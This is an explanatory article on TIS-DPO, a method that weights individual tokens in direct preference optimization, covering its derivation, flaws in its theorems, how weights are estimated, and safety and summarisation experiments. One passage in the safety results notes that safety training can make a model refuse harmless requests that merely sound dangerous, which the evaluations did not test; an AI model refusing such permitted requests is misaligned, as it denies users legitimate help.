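# TIS-DPO: weighting individual tokens in direct preference optimization

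## Why might some tokens deserve more weight than others in preference training?

TIS-DPO (token-level importance sampling for direct preference optimization) is a method for training language models on human preferences. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) proposed it as a change to direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used method from the year before. They released the paper in October 2024 and presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025. Its twelve authors come from Tsinghua University, Apple and the University of Illinois at Chicago. The first author, Aiwei Liu, did the work during an internship at Apple.

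A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. DPO counts every token of a response equally, but TIS-DPO gives each token its own weight. It estimates these weights by comparing two models, one biased towards good responses and one towards bad ones.

### From preference pairs to a loss

An annotator reads a prompt $x$ and two responses, then labels the better one the winning response $y_w$ and the other the losing response $y_l$. The annotator marks no words and gives no reasons, so the label covers the response as a whole.

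To turn such choices into numbers, most methods use a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. It gives each response a reward $r(x,y)$ and lets the probability of a choice depend only on the difference:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. A gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 2 about 0.88.

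Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older approach, first fits a reward model to the pairs and then trains the language model (the policy, $\pi_\theta$) to score highly under it. A policy trained on reward alone can drift into text that scores well only because the reward model is wrong about it. The training objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

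$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum p \log (p/q)$ measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is zero when they are identical. If two outcomes each have probability 0.5 under $p$, but 0.8 and 0.2 under $q$, the divergence is about 0.22. In preference training, the coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly the model is penalized for moving away from the reference model.

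Rafael Rafailov and five co-authors showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that one can skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The objective above has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ term cancels as soon as the Bradley-Terry formula takes the difference of the two rewards. What remains contains only the policy and the reference model, and training means making the observed choices as probable as possible:

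$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h(y_w) - \beta\, h(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad h(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

At this step in the TIS-DPO paper, Liu and colleagues mistakenly omit the $1/\beta$ in the optimal policy and write $-Z(x)$ instead of $+\beta \log Z(x)$. The term cancels anyway, and their loss is correct.

### One coefficient for every token

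A model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the same loss splits exactly into token terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{n_w} h_t(y_w) - \beta \sum_{t=1}^{n_l} h_t(y_l)\Big)\Big], \qquad h_t(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid c_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid c_t)}$$

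Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $c_t$ is the prompt together with the tokens before that position, $n_w$ and $n_l$ are the lengths of the winning and losing responses in tokens, and $h_t$ is the token log-ratio. The margin $m$ is the whole expression inside $\sigma$. Apart from the common $\beta$, every log-ratio has coefficient 1 in the winning response and −1 in the losing response. A training step therefore raises the log-probability of each winning token, and lowers that of each losing token, with the same factor $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. This factor is large when the model ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks once it separates the two responses well, but it is the same for every token in the pair. At the first step the policy equals the reference model, so every log-ratio is zero and the factor is $\beta/2$ for every token in every pair.

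In slides for the conference talk, Liu and colleagues describe this as treating tokens "with the same gradient", which slightly overstates it. The coefficient is the same for each token, but the effect on the model also depends on how probable the token already was. The push on a token's raw score, before the model converts scores to probabilities, is proportional to one minus the token's current probability. A token at 0.99 therefore barely moves, while a token at 0.1 moves much more. This difference depends on how predictable the token is, not on whether it made the response better or worse.

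Suppose a user asks how to get coffee out of a cotton shirt. The winning response is "Soak the stain in cold water and a little vinegar, as any fool knows." The losing one is "Blot it with a dry cloth, then iron the shirt while it is wet." The annotator chose sensibly, because ironing sets the stain, but the winning response also contains an insult, and the losing one contains good advice about blotting.

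| Phrase | Response | Quality | Direction of DPO's push |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Soak the stain in cold water and a little vinegar" | winning | sound | up |
| "as any fool knows" | winning | poor | up |
| "Blot it with a dry cloth" | losing | sound | down |
| "then iron the shirt while it is wet" | losing | poor | down |

Two of the four pushes go the wrong way. If both responses had opened with the same words, those tokens would have cancelled, because their log-ratios would be the same in both sums. Liu and colleagues argue that pushes in the wrong direction add substantial noise to training and make it less effective.

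One pair proves little, though, because a model trains on many thousands. Advice to blot a stain will appear more often in winning responses than in losing ones. If it appears in 600 winners and 400 losers, the net push is upwards and the model can learn that the advice is good from whole-response labels alone, but 800 of the 1,000 pushes cancel out. The complaint against equal coefficients is therefore mainly about efficiency, and it is strongest when data are scarce or when poor phrases consistently appear more often in winning responses than in losing ones.

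### Reading a log-ratio as a reward

A year after the original paper, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, gave reasons to think that DPO does learn to tell tokens apart. The derivation of DPO had treated a whole response as a single action. They derived the same loss again with each token as a separate action, the text so far being the situation in which the model acts. For the optimal policy they obtained

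$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the text so far, $a_t$ the next token, and $V^*$ the total reward that the best policy can still expect from a given point, with the KL penalty counted in. The left-hand side, $\beta$ times the token log-ratio, is the implicit token reward. It equals whatever reward the token earns on the spot plus the change it makes to the prospects of the rest of the response. Often only the second part matters. If a reward arrives at the end of the response alone, and the prospects stand at 1.0 before a token and at 0.2 after it, then that token's implicit reward is −0.8.

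The $V^*$ terms cancel when summed over a response, except for the value at the prompt, which both responses share. The token version therefore reduces to the ordinary DPO loss. For the same reason, preference pairs cannot determine where in a response the reward lies. Moving one unit of reward from a token to the next doesn't change any response's total or the choices the model predicts. An implicit token reward is thus one of many consistent ways to divide the credit. TIS-DPO takes its token rewards from log-ratios between two models, so they are ambiguous in the same way.

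Rafailov and colleagues offer evidence that the division makes sense. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, a job applicant had named a salary range of 38k to 45k and received an offer of 38k for an entry-level position. Rafailov and colleagues added two errors to a correct summary of the post, an offer of 250k and a "management position", and computed the implicit reward of every token in both versions. The rewards changed at the two errors and stayed comparable elsewhere, though the model had been trained only on labels for whole summaries. The researchers judged only a handful of examples by eye and call for larger studies, but the result weakens any claim that DPO cannot distinguish between tokens. Liu and colleagues accept the finding but reply that it describes what a trained model has learned, whereas the loss weights all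 tokens equally during training.

The same work explains that the probability of winning responses can fall during training, because "up" in the table above is the direction of only one term in the update. Averaged over text drawn from the reference model, the implicit reward equals $-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which is zero at the start and negative as soon as the two models differ. Developers commonly make the reference model by first training on the winning responses, so these are the texts whose average implicit reward must drop. In the summarisation runs that began this way, the implicit rewards of winning and losing responses both declined while the gap between them widened. Without the preliminary training, the rewards showed little trend, and those of winning responses stayed above zero. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Learning* (2026) still lists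 falling likelihood of preferred responses among the known faults of DPO and its relatives.

### Importance sampling

TIS-DPO uses importance sampling, a statistical method for estimating an average under one distribution from samples drawn from another. Suppose two outcomes have values 1 and 3. They appear in the samples with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, but we want their average under probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5. The target average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.0, while the plain average of the samples would be 1.4.

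The correction is to multiply each sample by its target probability divided by its sampling probability. For the first outcome the weight is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, and for the second it is 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. The weighted average is then 0.8 × 0.625 × 1 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 3 = 2.0, as it should be. In general,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[f(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[f(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right]$$

provided that the sampling distribution $q$ gives some probability to everything that can occur under the target $p$. The estimate is right on average, at a cost in precision. A single weighted sample in the example is worth either 0.625 or 7.5, and its variance is about 7.6, against 1 for a sample drawn from the target directly. Large weights on rare items make for noisy estimates.

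In TIS-DPO, the existing preference data serve as $q$. The target is a hypothetical ideal dataset in which the next token has the same expected reward at every position, so weighting tokens equally would do no harm. Liu and colleagues base this choice of ideal on a theorem.

### Theorem 1 and its limits

Theorem 1 treats each token's reward as a random variable that lies between $a_w$ and $b_w$ in the winning response and between $a_l$ and $b_l$ in the losing one. Let $S_w$ and $S_l$ be the average token rewards of the two responses. A pair counts as noise when $S_w \le S_l$, meaning that the response the annotator preferred does not have the higher average. The theorem gives an upper bound on the probability of this.

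The conference version proves it with McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result that *Gaussian concentration, integral probability metrics, and coupling functionals for infinite lattice systems* (2026) states in full. If changing any one of several independent variables can change a quantity by at most $\delta_i$, the probability that the quantity exceeds its mean by $u$ or more is at most $\exp(-2u^2 / \sum \delta_i^2)$. One token among $n_w$ can shift the winning average by at most $(b_w - a_w)/n_w$. Writing $\Delta$ for the expected gap between the averages, and assuming it is positive, one gets

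$$P(S_w \le S_l) \le \exp\left(-\frac{2\Delta^2}{\frac{(b_w-a_w)^2}{n_w} + \frac{(b_l-a_l)^2}{n_l}}\right)$$

The bound rises with the range of token rewards and falls as the expected gap between the averages grows. With 50 tokens in each response, rewards between −1 and 1, and an expected gap of 0.5, the bound is about 0.04. If the rewards range from −2 to 2, it rises to about 0.46. If the gap doubles to 1 and the range stays at −1 to 1, it drops to about four in a million.

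One sentence in the paper's main text nevertheless reverses the second relation, so that a greater difference in average reward brings more noise. The appendix has the correct version, in which the winner is more likely to really score higher when rewards fluctuate less within a response. The mistake was already in the paper's first version and was still on Liu and colleagues' slides in April 2025. It seems to be a slip of wording, since nothing later in the method depends on it. In the first version, Liu and colleagues also proved a different bound, using Hoeffding's inequality and a "chosen constant" $t$ in place of the gap. That bound holds only if $t$ is at most half the expected gap, a condition the theorem did not state. Without that condition, a large enough $t$ would make the noise seem to vanish.

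The assumption of independence is a more serious problem. As *Concentration without Independence via Information Measures* (2023) points out, McDiarmid's inequality allows variables to have different distributions but requires them to be independent. Token rewards aren't independent, because a false claim early on spoils the sentences that build on it, and *TIS-DPO* itself defines a token's reward in terms of the tokens before it. Suppose a winning response has 1,000 tokens whose rewards are all 1 with probability 0.6 and all −1 with probability 0.4, while every token in the losing response has reward 0. The expected gap is 0.2, and the formula puts the chance of noise at no more than two in a billion, but the true chance is 0.4. Versions of the inequality for dependent variables exist, but they need a measure of how strong the dependence is, which the theorem doesn't include.

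Even if tokens are independent, a higher upper bound on noise does not mean the data are noisier. Suppose each of 50 winning tokens has reward 0.5, except for a one-in-a-million chance of −10, and every losing token has reward 0. The wide range raises the bound to about 0.80, but the actual chance of noise is below one in a trillion. The theorem also compares average rewards, whereas the token-level Bradley-Terry model adds them, so a long response can have the lower average and the higher total. And the ideal dataset equalises only the expected reward at each position, so the range of possible rewards, which determines the bound, can stay just as wide. Theorem 1 gives a reasonable motive for evening out token rewards, but it does not establish that data with uneven rewards are noisier or that DPO trains worse on them.

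## How does TIS-DPO set the weights and use them in the loss?

The derivation of TIS-DPO starts from an imagined dataset and ends with a loss that a developer can compute on a real one.

### The ideal dataset

In Definition 1, Liu and colleagues express the defining property of the ideal dataset $\mathcal{D}^*$, an equal expected reward $R^*$ for the next token, as

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_t \sim \mathcal{D}^*(\cdot \mid c_t)}\big[r(y_t \mid c_t)\big] = R^* \quad \text{for every context } c_t$$

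The definition fixes only the average reward, although the TIS-DPO conference slides describe a dataset in which all tokens of a response have the same reward. Winning and losing responses each have their own $R^*$, which should be higher for winning responses.

Many distributions could have this property. Theorem 2 picks the one closest to the real data $\mathcal{D}$, by minimising the KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(\mathcal{D}^* \,\|\, \mathcal{D})$ in each context under two constraints: the probabilities must add up to one, and the expected reward must equal $R^*$. The proof uses Lagrange multipliers, a standard technique that adds each constraint to the quantity to be minimised, multiplied by an unknown number. Calling the number for the reward constraint $\mu$ and setting the derivative to zero gives $\log(\mathcal{D}^*/\mathcal{D}) = -\mu r + \text{constant}$, and therefore

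$$\mathcal{D}^*(y_t \mid c_t) = \frac{\mathcal{D}(y_t \mid c_t)}{w_t}, \qquad w_t = k\, e^{\mu\, r(y_t \mid c_t)}$$

The factor $k$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and $\mu$ is the value that produces the required $R^*$. Both depend on the context. The proof that Liu and colleagues first released has a wrong sign in the constant and gives the reciprocal of $k$, but neither error affects the method, because it sets $k$ to 1.

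Suppose that at some point in winning responses the next token is good (reward 1) in 80% of cases and poor (reward −1) in 20%, so the average reward is 0.6. With $\mu = 1$, $k$ is 0.84, and the weights are 2.28 for the good token and 0.31 for the poor one. Dividing each token's probability by its weight gives 0.35 for the good token and 0.65 for the poor one, which lowers the average reward to −0.30.

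The "ideal" winning data are therefore worse than the real data. This happens with any positive $\mu$ wherever rewards vary, because dividing by a weight that grows with reward makes good tokens rarer. For losing responses, Liu and colleagues use a negative $\mu$, which makes the ideal data better than the real data. If a losing context mirrors the one above, with the good token in 20% of cases, its average reward rises from −0.6 to 0.30. The ideal losing data would then have a higher reward than the ideal winning data, which violates the condition Liu and colleagues set. A negative $\mu$ for winning responses would keep the order right but would also give good tokens the smaller weights. Liu and colleagues chose the signs to get the weighting they wanted in the loss, and the theorem doesn't support that choice over the opposite one.

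Fixing $\mu$ also conflicts with Definition 1, which requires the same $R^*$ in every context. If the good and poor tokens are equally likely in a second context, $\mu = 1$ gives an average of −0.76 there, compared with −0.30 in the first. The theorem needs a different $\mu$ for each context, and sometimes no value works. For example, if every possible continuation of one text has a reward above 0.5 and every continuation of another has a reward below 0, no single $R^*$ can work for both.

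### From $1/w_t$ to $w_t$

On the ideal data, the policy should maximise the expected advantage of each token, minus the usual KL penalty. The advantage is $A = Q - V$, where $Q$ is the total reward to expect if this token comes next, and $V$ is the average of $Q$ over the possible next tokens. Since the ideal data don't exist, Liu and colleagues use the real data with the importance weight $\mathcal{D}^*/\mathcal{D} = 1/w_t$, and the objective becomes

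$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\frac{1}{w_t}\, A(c_t, y_t)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c_t) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid c_t)\big)$$

As in DPO, the solution multiplies the reference model's probabilities by an exponential:

$$\pi^*(y_t \mid c_t) = \frac{1}{Z_t}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid c_t)\, \exp\left(\frac{Q(c_t,y_t)}{w_t\,\beta}\right)$$

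Dividing the reward by $w_t$ has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by it. Solving for $Q$ then moves the weight from the denominator to the numerator:

$$Q(c_t,y_t) = w_t\,\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid c_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid c_t)} + w_t\,\beta \log Z_t$$

This is why the objective contains $1/w_t$ and the loss contains $w_t$. A good token in a winning response gets less weight in the objective, because the ideal data have fewer such tokens, but more weight in the loss.

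The last step uses a token-level version of the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of a choice depends on the difference between the summed advantages of the two responses. Subtracting $V$ from $Q$ cancels $Z_t$ and leaves a KL term, so the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TIS-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(u - \eta)\big]$$

$$u = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{n_w} w_t^w\, h_t(y_w) - \beta \sum_{t=1}^{n_l} w_t^l\, h_t(y_l)$$

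$$\eta = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{n_w} w_t^w\, K_t(y_w) - \beta \sum_{t=1}^{n_l} w_t^l\, K_t(y_l)$$

Here $h_t$ is the token log-ratio, as before, and $K_t(y) = D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c_t) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid c_t))$ measures how far the policy's next-token distribution has moved from the reference model's at that position. Liu and colleagues describe the result as a weighted version of TDPO, an earlier token-level method. Setting every weight to 1 and dropping $\eta$ gives the DPO loss.

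The $\eta$ term reduces how much a winning token adds to the margin when the model has to shift its whole distribution to raise that token's probability. For example, suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and a winning token has weight 2. The reference model gives the token a probability of 0.5, the policy gives it 0.8, and a single alternative takes the rest. The log-ratio is 0.47 and the divergence is 0.19, so the token adds 0.2 × (0.47 − 0.19), or about 0.055, to the margin, compared with 0.094 from $u$ alone. At the first training step $\eta$ has no effect, because the policy equals the reference model and both the divergence and its gradient are zero.

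### A larger $\beta$ and a larger gradient

According to the formula for the optimal policy, a token with weight 4 has an effective $\beta$ of 0.4 instead of 0.1, which should keep the policy closer to the reference model at that position. But the weight also multiplies the gradient. Apart from the contribution of $\eta$, the gradient with respect to a token's log-probability has magnitude $\beta\, w_t\, \sigma(-m)$, where the margin $m$ is now $u - \eta$, so it is four times as large for this token as for one with weight 1.

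*Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) describes the same structure in TI-DPO, a later method with a similar weighted loss. In TI-DPO, the weights change the direction of the update within each response, while the factor that both responses share keeps its form. Similarly, in TIS-DPO, $\sigma(-m)$ is common to every token in a pair, and the weights determine each token's relative contribution to the update.

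The larger gradient is the better guide to what a weight does in practice, because a label concerns only the total for a response. If the labels fixed each token's advantage separately, a heavily weighted token would reach its target after a smaller change in probability, and training would stop pushing it. Suppose two winning tokens have weights of 4 and 1, and training can adjust their log-ratios freely. Gradient steps on $u$ then raise the log-ratios in the proportion 4 to 1. If the tokens had equal advantages, the optimal policy would call for roughly 1 to 4, but with a single pair, nothing in the label corrects the split. The larger gradient is also the effect that Liu and colleagues want when they give important tokens more weight.

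### How far the claim of unbiasedness holds

On their poster, Liu and colleagues label the weighted solution "Unbiased!" For the reweighted objective, this follows from importance sampling if the weights are the true ones, which requires the right $k$ for each context. In the examples above, $k$ is 0.84 in the first context and 1.54 in the second, so setting it to 1 in both gives the second context 1.8 times its proper influence relative to the first.

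The proof also takes the earlier tokens from the real data and corrects only the next one. If every token came from the ideal distribution, the earlier tokens would be distributed differently too, and correcting for this would require multiplying the weights of all the tokens so far. Leaving this product out is practical because it can become extremely large or small in long responses. But the ideal dataset in the proof then contains only single next tokens, each following a real context, and no complete ideal responses.

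The derivation is no longer unbiased once Liu and colleagues draw the next token from the policy instead of the data to solve for the optimal policy. They say this is usual in offline reinforcement learning. However, the factor $1/w_t$ converts averages over $\mathcal{D}$ into averages over $\mathcal{D}^*$, so tokens drawn from $\pi_\theta$ would need the factor $\mathcal{D}^*/\pi_\theta$ instead.

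The objective as printed has another problem because it uses the advantage of the policy being trained, and a policy's advantage always averages to zero over its own choices. If $w_t$ is the same for every candidate token, only the KL penalty remains, so the best policy is the reference model. The derivation can avoid this by computing $Q$ and $V$ for a fixed policy, and the appendix states the result with the reference model's $Q$. But using the reference model's $V$ as well would reverse the divergence in $\eta$, to $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, and flip its sign. The conference paper has one direction in the main text and the other in the appendix. The difference matters little in practice, since removing $\eta$ barely changed the results.

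To solve for the policy, the appendix assumes that $w_t$ depends on the position $t$ and not on the token $y_t$. Under Theorem 2, though, the weight is a function of the token's reward, and a later part of the appendix describes it as depending on the token in the data. Without the assumption, the $\log Z_t$ terms would not cancel and the loss would have a different form. TIS-DPO therefore computes a weight from the token that occurred and applies it to all the alternatives at that position.

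This leads to a contradiction at the first token where the two responses in a preference pair differ. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the context at that point is identical, but the two tokens usually have different weights. If the winning token has weight 4 and the losing token has weight 1.5, the formula gives two different optimal policies for the same context, and a model can only have one.

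*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) also derives a weighted loss, but starts from a KL penalty with a weight on each token. This fits the reading of $w_t \beta$ as a separate $\beta$ for each position. The paper calls the resulting policy only "near optimal" and analyses its error relative to the true optimum, which it treats as intractable. Liu and colleagues offer no such error analysis for the step from their objective to their loss, and their conference revision left Theorem 2 and the proof of unbiasedness unchanged. Their derivation is best taken as motivation for the loss, and experiments have to show whether the loss works.

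### Estimating the weights

Nobody knows the true token rewards, so Liu and colleagues estimate them from two contrastive models, $\pi^+$, biased towards winning responses, and $\pi^-$, biased towards losing ones. If $\pi^+$ gives a token a higher probability than $\pi^-$ does, the token counts as good:

$$w_t = k \cdot \exp\left(\mu \cdot \text{clamp}\left(\log \frac{\pi^+(y_t \mid c_t)}{\pi^-(y_t \mid c_t)},\; L,\; U\right)\right)$$

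The clamp replaces any value below $L$ with $L$ and any value above $U$ with $U$, which prevents a few extreme ratios from dominating training. The settings are $k = 1$, $L = -0.5$ and $U = 1.5$, with $\mu = 1$ for winning responses and $\mu = -1$ for losing ones. Good tokens in the winning response and bad tokens in the losing one therefore get high weights. The weight depends exponentially on the estimated reward, although the paper describes it as proportional. Within the limits, adding 1 to a winning token's estimated reward multiplies its weight by 2.7. The weights are fixed before the main training begins.

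The three variants of the method differ in how they build the two models:

- **TIS-DPO(P)** uses the original model with two different prompts, such as "You are a harmless Assistant" for $\pi^+$ and "You are a harmful Assistant" for $\pi^-$. It needs no extra training, but someone has to write prompts that express the desired contrast. Liu and colleagues did not use it for summarisation, where they found such prompts hard to design.
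- **TIS-DPO(S)** uses supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given texts. One copy of the model learns from the winning responses and another from the losing ones.
- **TIS-DPO(D)** trains $\pi^+$ with ordinary DPO. For $\pi^-$ it swaps the winning and losing responses in every pair and runs DPO again, so that the model learns to prefer what annotators rejected. With the weighted run at the end, this makes three rounds of preference training where DPO needs one.

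In TIS-DPO(D), the log-ratio between the two models equals the difference between their implicit token rewards, divided by the $\beta$ used to train them. If both runs start from the same reference model with $\beta = 0.1$, a reward difference of just 0.15 reaches the upper limit of 1.5. The weights are also ambiguous, because different ways of dividing reward among tokens can fit the preference labels equally well. For example, under Theorem 2, with $\mu = 1$ and $k$ fixed, moving a reward of 1 from one token in the winning response to the next divides the first token's weight by 2.7 and multiplies the second's by 2.7.

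The (S) and (D) variants learn their weights from the same labels as the main training. In the earlier example, the advice to blot a stain appeared in 600 winning and 400 losing responses. If we treat the phrase as one token, and $\pi^+$ gives it 1.5 times the probability that $\pi^-$ does, its weight is 1.5 in winning responses and 0.67 in losing ones. The net upward push grows from 200 units to 600 × 1.5 − 400 × 0.67, or about 633. Far less of the training signal cancels out, which is how token weights are meant to make training more efficient. But an empty compliment with the same counts would get the same boost, because these weights amplify whatever patterns are in the labels, including misleading ones. TIS-DPO(P) can in principle add information from outside the labels, because its contrast comes from what the original model already associates with the two prompts.

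*PORT* (2026), which proposes another token-weighting method, objects that TIS-DPO needs an additional model to estimate the weights, which adds computation and a risk that the model generalises wrongly. The objection applies to (S) and (D), though PORT is inaccurate in saying that the weights come from an "external reward model", since both contrastive models are versions of the language model itself. The prompted variant trains no additional model, but it still has to run the original one under both prompts.

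### A worked example

The two responses about the coffee stain show what the formula does. The probabilities are invented, and each word stands for one token.

| Token | Response | $\pi^+$ | $\pi^-$ | Log-ratio | After clamp | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cold" | winning | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1.79 | 1.50 | 4.48 |
| "and" | winning | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| "fool" | winning | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.69 | −0.50 | 0.61 |
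| "iron" | losing | 0.05 | 0.20 | −1.39 | −0.50 | 1.65 |
| "Blot" | losing | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

TIS-DPO pushes "cold" up more than seven times as hard as "fool", and pushes "iron" down more than three times as hard as "Blot". All the weights are positive, so every token still moves in the same direction as under DPO, even when that direction is wrong. The insult still gets an upward push, at 61% of the strength it would have with a weight of 1, and the clamp stops the push on any winning token from falling below that level.

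The limits on the weights also differ between the two responses, because the formula clamps the log-ratio before multiplying by $\mu$. Weights range from 0.61 to 4.48 in winning responses, but only from 0.22 to 1.65 in losing ones. The worst token in a losing response therefore gets little more than a third of the weight of the best token in a winning one. Without the clamp, "iron" would have had a weight of 4. Clamping after the multiplication would give both responses the same range.

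This affects the balance between whole responses. If a winning response of 100 tokens has 70 with a log-ratio of 1 and 30 with a log-ratio of −1, and a losing response of the same length has the proportions reversed, the weights add up to about 208 for the winning response and 126 for the losing one. *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025) attributes DPO's bias towards long answers to this kind of imbalance, which arises in DPO because each token has weight 1 and winning responses are usually longer. In TIS-DPO the winning response can have more total weight even when the lengths are equal, so a comparison with DPO tests both a change in the balance between the two responses and a change in the weighting of tokens within them.

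## What did the authors' experiments show?

Liu and colleagues tested TIS-DPO mainly on safety training. They trained two open models of about seven billion parameters, LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B, on two sets of preference pairs, PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic-HH. The first contains many prompts that ask for help with harmful acts, and the second covers helpfulness as well as harmlessness. In smaller experiments they trained GPT-J-6B on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries, and Llama3-8B on UltraFeedback, which mixes general dialogue with reasoning and maths. The main runs made one pass through the data on eight A100 GPUs, with $\beta = 0.1$.

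The comparison methods were DPO, TDPO and three others. PPO is the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for training against a separate reward model, IPO is a variant of DPO with a different loss, and KTO needs only a good-or-bad label for each response instead of pairs. The safety experiments have five measures:

- The safe rate is the share of answers that Llama-Guard, a classifier model, labels safe when the prompts are harmful requests from the AdvBench and JailbreakBench collections.
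- The harm score comes from another model, Beaver-Cost. Lower is safer, and scores can be negative.
- The helpfulness score comes from Beaver-Reward, which rates answers to ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset.
- MT-bench is a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades out of ten.
- The win rate is how often GPT-4 prefers a model's answer to that of the DPO-trained model, on prompts from the dataset's own test set.

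### Safety results

These are the results for LLaMA2-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF, with KTO as the strongest of the other methods:

| Method | Safe rate | Harm score | Helpfulness | MT-bench | Win rate against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.4% | 5.6 | 7.9 | 4.1 | – |
| KTO | 79.8% | 4.1 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 58.3% |
| TIS-DPO(P) | 75.9% | 4.6 | 8.0 | 4.1 | 49.4% |
| TIS-DPO(S) | 89.6% | 3.2 | 7.8 | 4.3 | 66.7% |
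| TIS-DPO(D) | 96.7% | 0.1 | 8.0 | 4.3 | 79.3% |

The share of unsafe answers fell from 25.6% under DPO to 3.3% under TIS-DPO(D). Helpfulness barely changed, so the high win rate probably comes mostly from safer answers. GPT-4 judged which answer was "more helpful and safe", so the win rate doesn't separate the two qualities.

The steady helpfulness score rules out a model that refuses everything. But none of the five measures specifically tests whether the model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Safety training can cause such refusals, and a model that makes them could still score well on ordinary instructions.

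The results were similar for the other three combinations of model and dataset. For Mistral-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF, the safe rate rose from 81.2% with DPO to 98.7% with TIS-DPO(D), which won 80.5% of comparisons. On Anthropic-HH, the safe rate rose from 56.7% to 92.6% for LLaMA2-7B and from 63.3% to 92.6% for Mistral-7B, with win rates of 83.8% and 85.4%. Helpfulness on that dataset also rose, from 8.4 to 9.2 for LLaMA2-7B and from 8.6 to 9.1 for Mistral-7B, although KTO also reached 9.1 with Mistral-7B.

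The results table contains some suspicious repetitions. For LLaMA2-7B, the rows for TDPO and TIS-DPO(P) are identical in all eight columns other than win rate, across both datasets. Two different methods are very unlikely to match this closely, so one row is probably a copy of the other. On Anthropic-HH, TIS-DPO(S) has a safe rate of 81.4% with both base models, and TIS-DPO(D) has 92.6% with both. That could be chance or another copying error. The harm scores for TIS-DPO(D) differ between the two models, and both are far better than DPO's, at 1.5 against 6.3 for LLaMA2-7B and 0.4 against 5.9 for Mistral-7B.

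The safe-rate gains quoted in the paper's text also don't match its table. Liu and colleagues write that their method improves the safe rate over the previous best by 26.1% on PKU-SafeRLHF and 20.0% on Anthropic-HH. In the table, TIS-DPO(D) leads the best other method on the two base models by 16.9 and 13.2 percentage points on PKU-SafeRLHF, and by 21.4 and 26.8 on Anthropic-HH. Relative improvements don't give the quoted figures either. The quoted gains in harm score, 4.9 and 4.6, do match the table's average lead over KTO across the two base models, but KTO was not always the best of the other methods.

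These errors don't change the ranking, and the gains are too large to be due to chance in the selection of test prompts. With 600 prompts, for instance, a safe rate near 75% would have a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, and one near 97% about 0.7. But training also varies with the random seed, and Liu and colleagues report no repeat runs, so differences of a point or two mean little. The main base models date from 2023, and the largest model in any experiment has eight billion parameters.

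### Summaries and general dialogue

For summarisation, Liu and colleagues started from a public version of GPT-J-6B that already had supervised training on the task. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with the preferred ones in the dataset. TIS-DPO(D) won most often, followed by TIS-DPO(S), and both beat DPO and TDPO at every sampling temperature (a setting for how random the output is). The paper plots these win rates without listing the numbers. Liu and colleagues explain TIS-DPO(D)'s lead over TIS-DPO(S) by citing two more lines in the plot, for models trained to favour the rejected summaries, but the published figure's legend doesn't list them.

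A known fault of DPO is that it can make winning responses less probable. In this experiment, the rewards of both winning and losing summaries fell during DPO training. With TIS-DPO, the winning reward rose while the losing one fell, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that the weights help the model learn.

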